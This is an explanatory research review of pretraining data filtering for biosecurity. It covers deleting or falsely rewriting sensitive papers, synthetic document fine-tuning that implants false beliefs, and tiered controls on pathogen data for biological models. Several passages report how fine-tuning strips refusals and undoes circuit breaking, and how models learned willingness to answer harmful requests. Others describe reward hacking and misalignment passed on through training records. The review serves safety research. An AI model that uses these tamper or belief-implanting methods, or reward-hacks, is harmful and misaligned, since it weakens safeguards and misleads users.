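A model can infer a hidden fact more reliably when the rest of the data leaves fewer plausible answers. Many bacteria that infect people grow best near 37°C, so a model can often guess a redacted incubation temperature. That guess will be wrong for an unusual strain that needs 29°C, and only a document that reflects this exception can correct it.

A randomly assigned ten-digit telephone number is an extreme case. It has ten billion possible values, so identifying the right one takes about 33 bits of information. If no remaining document depends on the number, the data contain none of those bits. Names of people, passwords and the exact results of unpublished experiments are often similar, though the remaining documents usually contain some information about them.

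EleutherAI's filtered models scored near chance on WMDP-Bio, which is evidence that this protection extends to many scientific facts. If the models could have worked out the missing answers from the general science that remained, they would have scored higher. But they were small, so the result may not hold for today's much more capable models. Liu and colleagues likewise found that every deleted passage their models recreated either had near-copies in the training data or followed an obvious pattern.

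### How often a fact has to appear

Even a fact that stays in the data may appear too rarely for a model to learn it. In *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier version of their study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on books that contained artificial passages. When a passage appeared once, the test for whether the model had seen it had an AUC of 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. Ten exact copies raised the AUC to 0.90, while ten versions that each differed in about a third of their tokens raised it to 0.68.

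This test detects even a faint trace, but a model usually needs many more copies of a passage to recite it. Learning an implied fact seems to take even more. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, although they didn't look for the smallest number that would work. So a developer who can't find every mention of a fact may still keep a model from learning it by removing most of them, if the fact is arbitrary and few mentions remain.

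No single number of mentions is safe for every model. Models sometimes memorise text they have seen only once, and larger models memorise more from the same data. When Liu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens, the smallest could complete 76,648 of the tested passages and the largest 175,813.

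## Deleting dangerous documents compared with rewriting them falsely

A language model can sometimes use other text to fill in correctly what was redacted from a document. A developer could try to prevent this by replacing the redacted text with something false. EleutherAI tried both deletion and false rewriting on biology papers. Deletion removed much of the knowledge the group tested for. Adding false versions of the papers gave no convincing further benefit and often raised the models' scores on those tests. Other researchers have made models accept false claims, but they used tens of thousands of consistent documents about a single fact.

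### Choosing what to delete

The group, led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, wanted a safeguard for models that anyone can download. Anyone with a model's parameters can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so the researchers tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous information at all.

The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens richer in academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. To build a filter, they had a language model read 15,231 sensitive papers and list their technical terms. They dropped terms also common in general biology, which left 6,178. In a test, 98% of sensitive documents contained enough of these terms for the filter to catch them.

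The strong filter deleted every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which deleted only 4.96%.

When the group set the classifier to delete only documents it rated more likely than not to be sensitive, it removed 0.94% of the first-stage documents, about a ninth as many as the list of terms removed. This more precise filtering would have needed little extra computing, since running the classifier on both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

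### What the filtered models still knew

Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology test, so the group used two stricter versions. For the multiple-choice version, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In the fill-in version, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, without showing it the four answers together, and counts the most probable as its choice.

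| Training data | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Fill-in (1,076 questions) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With this many questions, chance alone moves a biology score by about 1.5 points, so the two filters are hard to tell apart. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is much larger.

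The strong filter removed the model's whole lead over guessing on the fill-in version, but only 42% of it on the multiple-choice version. The multiple-choice options may still contain clues, even after the group cleaned them. The model may also have picked up enough fragments to recognise a right answer. The researchers ruled out a third explanation, that filtering had left the model unused to exam questions. They trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both improved by about two points.

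The unfiltered model hadn't learned much either. EleutherAI trained its models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.63% and 46.28% on the two versions of the test. A model that learns more from every document might also learn more from the sensitive ones that a filter misses.

### Retraining and information in the prompt

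The filtered models resisted later training better than models protected in other ways. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on sensitive papers, they still scored below the unfiltered model. Most earlier tests of such safeguards had stopped within 1,600 steps.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject. This protection failed quickly. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, while the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

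The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle. WMDP reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those cover relatively harmless material.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, object that slow relearning doesn't prove that information is absent, because other properties of a model also affect how fast it learns. This weakens the case for filtering as a barrier to retraining, but it doesn't affect the scores measured before any retraining.

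Deletion gives little protection when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models, for example, succeeded when they were given scientific abstracts. A model with web search could therefore recover much of the deleted material if it is online. The researchers point out that the user could also search for it directly, so in that case the model may add little.

Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so it is a useful addition to filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

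A company that keeps its model's parameters private could benefit from this weakness. It could delete sensitive papers from the training data, store them in a separate database, and let the model read them only when it is working for a trusted user.

### Deletion at AI companies

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, that covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. They used a classifier to find harmful text in the pretraining data and trained new models from scratch without it. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the margin by which the models' accuracy exceeded random guessing by 33%.

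The drop in score was smaller than that percentage suggests. A summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives scores of 33.7% before filtering and about 30.8% after. If guessing earns 25%, the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The comparable figure for the strong filter on multiple-choice questions is 42%, so the two studies roughly agree, although they used different models and tests. Both found little or no loss of general ability.

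OpenAI also reports, in the documentation for its open-weight model, that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). EleutherAI complains that developers who mention such filtering don't publish how much they removed or how much difference it made.

### False versions of the same papers

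In an appendix, EleutherAI tested whether training a model on false versions of sensitive papers works better than just deleting the papers. The group had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways. One version kept the basic biology but replaced advanced details, such as numbers, technical terms and names, with plausible but wrong ones. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. The researchers applied the strong filter, then mixed one of the versions into the second stage of training.

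The example sentences in this table are invented.

| Treatment of the papers | What the model might read | Biology scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "The yeast grew fastest at 30°C." | 42.97% and 36.34% |
| Delete | Nothing | 35.37% and 24.44% |
| Replace, with subtle errors | "The yeast grew fastest at 44°C." | No convincing gain over deletion |
| Replace, with gross errors | "The yeast grew fastest in its nucleus, the control centre of the cell." | No convincing gain over deletion |

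The group published the results for the rewritten papers only as charts. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on real sensitive papers, those trained on the false versions learned slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. They resisted the other attacks no better than models with deletion alone, and sometimes worse. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores for sensitive knowledge.

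The higher scores surprised the researchers. One explanation they suggest is that the rewritten papers were still full of biology, which may have made the models better at exploiting clues in the test and so better at guessing. This explanation fits the multiple-choice questions better than the fill-in ones, where the model has no options to compare.

They also suspect that the false papers didn't form a consistent false account, because Claude rewrote each one separately. Inconsistent falsehoods, like random label errors, give a model no particular wrong answer to learn.

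The amount of text may also have mattered. The original papers contain about 150 million tokens. If the rewritten papers were about as long and the model was trained on each one once, they made up 0.3% of the second stage, and a false claim that appeared in a single paper had about 6,000 tokens around it.

Models probably also learned real biology from some of the false papers. The researchers argue that models can't learn correct facts from incorrect information if the rewriting is done properly. But the subtle version was designed to keep basic biology, and Claude could easily have left some advanced facts intact.

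### What the comparison leaves open

The fill-in test left almost no room for false rewriting to improve on deletion, which had already lowered the score to the level of guessing. A false belief would lower it further only if the falsehood happened to be one of the three wrong answers. A model that confidently gives a wrong temperature could therefore get the same score as one that has no idea. False rewriting is meant to produce the first kind of model rather than the second, and this test can't measure the difference.

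The group also added the false papers only to filtered data. A developer whose filter misses many documents might want falsehoods to outweigh the true ones that remain, but testing this would require data with a known share of true papers. Adding the same amount of accurate, harmless biology instead would be another useful comparison. If scores rose just as much, leftover facts in the false papers couldn't be the reason.

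So the experiment is good evidence that cheap, paper-by-paper rewriting adds little to thorough deletion, but much weaker evidence about false rewriting in general.

The group had no more success when it tried to change models' behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. EleutherAI suggests that scientific knowledge depends on precise details found in relatively few documents, while a habit such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests doesn't require any particular fact.

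To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two small chat models, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. For the fine-tuning data, Claude rewrote answers to harmful requests so that they were willing but incompetent. Another model then graded both models' replies to new harmful requests from 0 to 1, counting both willingness and success. Without any attack, fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.24 for the unfiltered model and from 0 to 0.27 for the filtered one. The models seem to have learned the willingness. Fine-tuning made the unfiltered model more resistant to one kind of attack, which fills the prompt with examples, but it barely helped the filtered model.

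### Making a model accept one false fact

False documents can work when they agree with one another. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested synthetic document fine-tuning, a method developed at Anthropic. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model uses this description to write about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

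One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned model used the false temperature in practical tasks such as writing software for a smart oven. The implanted beliefs weakened only slightly when the researchers warned models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The models also mostly held their position in debates with another model, and often argued back.

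The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Across 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to a falsehood predicted fairly well how effectively training instilled it.

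Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what mattered:

- Consistency between documents and direct statements of the claim helped a lot.
- Realism mattered much less.
- Attributing the claim to real experts, invented ones or nobody made no difference.
- Paraphrases of a single text were enough for a model to repeat the claim, but it needed varied documents to apply the claim to other problems.

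These findings suggest that the false biology papers failed because they weren't consistent and because too little text supported each falsehood. Models typically began to accept a false claim after training on 1 to 5 million tokens about it, at least 160 times the 6,000 or so in a single rewritten paper. Implausibility is a less likely explanation, because the filter had already removed most of the text that contradicted the false papers.

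Applying the method to a whole subject would be expensive but not impossible. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, and falsifying every answer at 20 million tokens each would take about 25 billion tokens, half as many as the second training stage in Deep Ignorance. At $80 per claim, the rate the researchers paid for most of their documents, it would cost about $100,000. Related claims could share documents, which would reduce both figures. But nobody in these studies tried to implant a thousand connected falsehoods at once, and keeping them consistent would get harder as the number grew.

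False facts supplied in a prompt are less stable than those learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept such facts. They did better than ordinary models given the same facts, but when a user challenged them over several turns, they still gave way more than models that had learned the falsehood in training.

It's also hard to say when a model believes something. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies and that measuring them is the core problem. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to keep reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) from leading to wider misbehaviour. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The documents contained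 around 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact, but training on them didn't prevent the misbehaviour.

### Wrong captions and missing details

An experiment with video generators compares false and missing information more cleanly. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on short clips of letters moving across a black background. A program drew the clips, so the researchers knew every letter's colour, size, speed and direction, and could precisely make a caption wrong, for example by calling a green letter red, or incomplete, by leaving out the colour.

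Missing and wrong details in the captions both made the models much worse at following instructions, but wrong details did more harm. Models trained on damaged captions needed up to two to four times as much compute to match the loss of models trained on correct ones. When the damage was moderate, fine-tuning afterwards on a small set of correct captions recovered at most 55% of the lost picture accuracy.

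False information probably did more harm here because it contradicted true information that was still in the training set. Each wrong caption made the link between a word and what it looks like less reliable. In the biology experiment, the filter had already removed most of the true papers, so the false ones had much less to disrupt. This fits the earlier result that randomising most labels can limit learning more than deleting those examples. False rewriting may therefore be most useful where deletion is incomplete, a case the biology experiment did not test.

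### The costs of teaching falsehoods

A model trained without a particular temperature in its data may guess it or respond that it lacks the information, but a model trained on a false temperature will confidently give it to anyone who asks, including students, doctors and people working on vaccines. A wrong instruction about disinfection could hurt someone in a laboratory.

False beliefs also affect answers to other questions. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This suggests that the model had absorbed the belief, but it also means that a developer can't easily limit the belief's effects to the dangerous subject. When trained without some precautions, Slocum and colleagues' models also mentioned the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

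A model trained with dangerous documents deleted readily uses a sensitive paper that someone puts in its prompt, which is the main weakness of deletion. A model trained on false rewrites might believe them firmly enough to reject the paper, though nobody has shown this for biology. But it might also reject a correct paper from a trusted researcher, and in that case a company could not restore the knowledge simply by supplying the documents.

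Models may also learn something from the documents that nobody intended to teach. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on models trained on artificial records of AI agents at work. If the model that wrote the records had been set up to behave badly, the models trained on them became more misaligned, even after researchers removed every harmful action. Records that were benign from the start increased misalignment less. A model told to write convincing falsehoods could conceivably pass on a tendency to deceive in the same way, although this study didn't test that.

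Finally, the falsehoods may be detectable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on false documents biases a model's internal activity towards their subject. Mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how strongly the model accepted the false claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. The classifier identified most of the false claims, missing only the most plausible ones. People who download a model can inspect it this way, so falsehoods may offer the least protection in open models, which most need a safeguard built into their training.

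## Withholding parts of pathogen data from biological models

Some AI models learn biology directly from genetic and protein sequences rather than from written text. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3, kept certain viruses out of the training data, and the models did much worse on those viruses as a result. Some biosecurity researchers now want to put the tightest limits on laboratory measurements that show what a virus's sequence does. That would be a form of redaction, and there is much less evidence about it than about leaving out the sequences altogether.

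### Sequences and measurements

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain built from about 20 kinds of amino acid. A model can learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the protein model ESM3 instead learns to predict parts of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function that have been hidden from it.

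Evo 2 can infer some of what a piece of DNA does, even though nothing in its training data describes this, because evolution has already filtered the sequences. Organisms with a badly damaged gene tend to die out, so a DNA letter that stays the same across thousands of species is probably important. Evo 2 gives that letter a high probability and any replacement a low one, in effect predicting that the replacement would be harmful. Without further training, it could predict which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful.

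The other kind of data links a sequence to a measured property. For example, a laboratory can make hundreds of altered versions of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow, and record how brightly each one glows. Such measurements are much scarcer than sequences. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes the usual approach, in which developers pretrain a model on large amounts of unlabelled DNA and then fine-tune it on smaller, labelled datasets.

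Publishing the sequences without their brightness values would remove the same column from every record. Because this degradation is systematic, a model couldn't fill the gaps by averaging over more records. It would have to infer brightness from the sequences or from side information.

### The five levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal in *Science*. The proposal covers only data that laboratories create in future.

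| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi, among others) | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
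| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Users with an approved purpose |
| BDL-4 | Changes that strengthen such traits, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed advance screening |

New viral sequences would therefore be under light controls, at BDL-1. Adding information about function can move them up to BDL-2, 3 or 4.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system that lets them run programs on the data but not remove it. Staff would check results before releasing them, and the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data would stay in the system. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would be guaranteed decisions by a deadline and could appeal them.

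Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of function to matter most because cells and organisms are so complex that a virus's genome alone is a poor guide to how the virus behaves. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. Several existing models predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus survives and reproduces, from sequences alone. They write that the levels will need revision if models can learn enough this way.

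EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design 96 new fluorescent proteins and tested them in a laboratory. Some glowed, including an unusual one that was 50 times dimmer than natural versions. The researchers used it as the starting point for another 96 designs, several of which were about as bright as natural proteins. The model could propose working proteins, but the researchers needed the measurements to know which design to build on.

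### Coarser or noisier versions

Bloomfield and colleagues don't propose releasing blurred or noisy measurements to the public. Their closest ideas have other purposes:

- Trusted research environments would, where feasible, store summaries or embeddings (numerical descriptions computed by a model) instead of raw sequences.
- Staff could restrict what leaves the environment to totals, averages and other statistics.
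- Data providers could plant realistic but biologically impossible records, so that anyone who opened one would set off an alarm.

Embeddings may hide less information than they seem to. A classifier that Brixi and colleagues trained on Evo 2's embeddings set a record for predicting which BRCA1 variants are harmful, so the embeddings had clearly kept a lot of information about function.

The planted records resemble the false biology papers in EleutherAI's experiment, and a model trained on stolen copies might learn something untrue. But the records are meant to expose intruders, and Bloomfield and colleagues want them designed so that legitimate researchers don't use them by accident.

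The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. Its chapter on data treats noise and corruption mainly as dangers. It warns that errors can multiply when the output of models trained on bad data becomes training data for others, and that false records could waste time during an epidemic. The chapter also says that including deliberately corrupted data in training can make models more resistant to attacks, but this is meant to protect the models, not to limit what they learn.

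The experiments with noisy labels give another reason to doubt that degrading data limits what a model learns. If a laboratory added independent noise to thousands of brightness measurements, the errors would largely cancel as a model learned the general pattern. Rounding would hide the exact brightness of each protein, but a model could still learn which changes increase brightness, even from labels as coarse as "brighter" and "dimmer".

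### What Evo 2 and ESM3 lost

Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data. The model predicted the genomes of these viruses poorly, and its probabilities did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. Its predictions of mutation effects in bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of leading protein models.

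EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data only for the small, 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3 that anyone can download. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences from viruses and from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, lists 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training set, so the filter removed a tiny share of the data.

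The company also used a form of redaction. It deleted 14% of the keywords that the model uses to describe protein function because they referred to viruses or toxins, but it kept broader terms that also apply to harmless proteins.

To measure the effect of these steps, EvolutionaryScale trained a second model with the same amount of computing but no filtering. In the first two rows of the table, a score of 1 means the model ranks mutations in the same order as laboratory experiments, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. In the last row, 1 means a perfect prediction of the protein's shape.

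| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in non-viral proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Predicting the structures of viral proteins | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Filtering reduced the model's modest ability to rank viral mutations by about 40% and barely affected its ability with other proteins. Later research, summarised by Bloomfield and colleagues, found that further training can restore some of the ability that such exclusions remove, a risk Brixi and colleagues had acknowledged.

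Few developers take even this precaution. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that only 1.4% of biological models that aren't language models have any documented safeguards. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the five levels, says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

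### Can anyone pick out the harmful part?

The National Academies doubt that developers can remove only the harmful part of the data. Researchers often can't tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They therefore can't say in advance which data points to remove to stop a model from predicting what would make a virus more virulent while preserving its ability to predict that a modified virus in a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the National Academies expect would hinder research. They recommend that the government fund more public, high-quality biological datasets instead.

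The ESM3 results partly support this. The filter weakened predictions about viral proteins in general, including any that would help with vaccines or the monitoring of new variants. EvolutionaryScale reports one such use, in which BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on coronavirus proteins and flagged all 16 Covid variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. But excluding millions of sequences barely weakened predictions about non-viral proteins, so a broad exclusion doesn't have to make a model worse at the rest of biology.

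The five levels avoid part of the problem because they sort whole types of data by the property measured, which doesn't require anyone to trace a prediction back to individual data points. They also restrict who can use the data, so an approved vaccine researcher could still train a model on all of it. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access", but not through anonymous downloads that nobody can track.

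This answer depends on secure environments where researchers can do serious work. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that these would be expensive, because they need enough computing power to train large models, and ask the US Congress to help pay for them. The National Academies describe a similar system at All of Us, a US health research programme, where scientists can build models inside the system but can't take them out. The Academies say this restriction may make it an unsuitable example for governing the data that biological models train on.

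Supporters think controlled sharing could also help research. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that common standards for classifying data could improve its quality, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* presents secure, tiered data sharing as a way to serve both research and security. But Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-modelling researchers, told the US standards agency that it expected no consensus on which of the safeguards it listed, including restricting training data, would work best.

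### Data during an outbreak

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, applies the five levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

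Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this problem and recommend expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. The post's author replies that a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps before its members had met. The author supports the framework but wants an exception that takes effect quickly, without committee deliberation.

Limiting the rules to newly created data wouldn't help here, because all data on a newly discovered virus are new. An automatic exemption would be faster than a panel, but it would release the most sensitive measurements when few people are immune to the virus.

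### What the remaining data can supply

When developers leave out pathogen sequences, models seem to learn only part of the missing information from related data. Evo 2 was trained on the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria and of organisms from every major branch of life, but it learned nothing measurable from them about the effects of mutations in human viruses. EleutherAI's filtered language models similarly failed to learn most of the missing biology from the remaining science.

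Filtered models can still apply general rules about proteins to viruses. The filtered ESM3 predicted the structures of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered model, probably because all proteins fold according to the same physics. The filtered model scored 0.17 for viral mutations, about the same as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature. It could have learned that much from any large collection of proteins.

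Withholding only the measurements leaves much more to learn from, because the sequences also contain evidence about function. The unfiltered ESM3 scored 0.28 on viral mutations, which roughly indicates what a small model can infer when it has the sequences. An older, much simpler method, which compares related versions of each protein, did considerably better than the filtered model. The proposal does not restrict existing data, so already published sequences would remain available for such comparisons.

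Developers can also fill gaps in their data with predictions. Measured structures and functions were too scarce to train ESM3, so EvolutionaryScale added hundreds of millions of artificial data points, including predicted structures and functions. Predictions can't add information beyond the data they are based on, but they let a model use public data more fully.

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same sequences, one with the measurements and one without. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic comparisons like this, which measure the effect of including or excluding particular datasets. A first version could use harmless proteins, just as Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for weapons research. The test would also need models of several sizes, because a larger model may infer far more from the same sequences. The largest ESM3 has 98 billion parameters,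 70 times as many as the version that scored 0.28.
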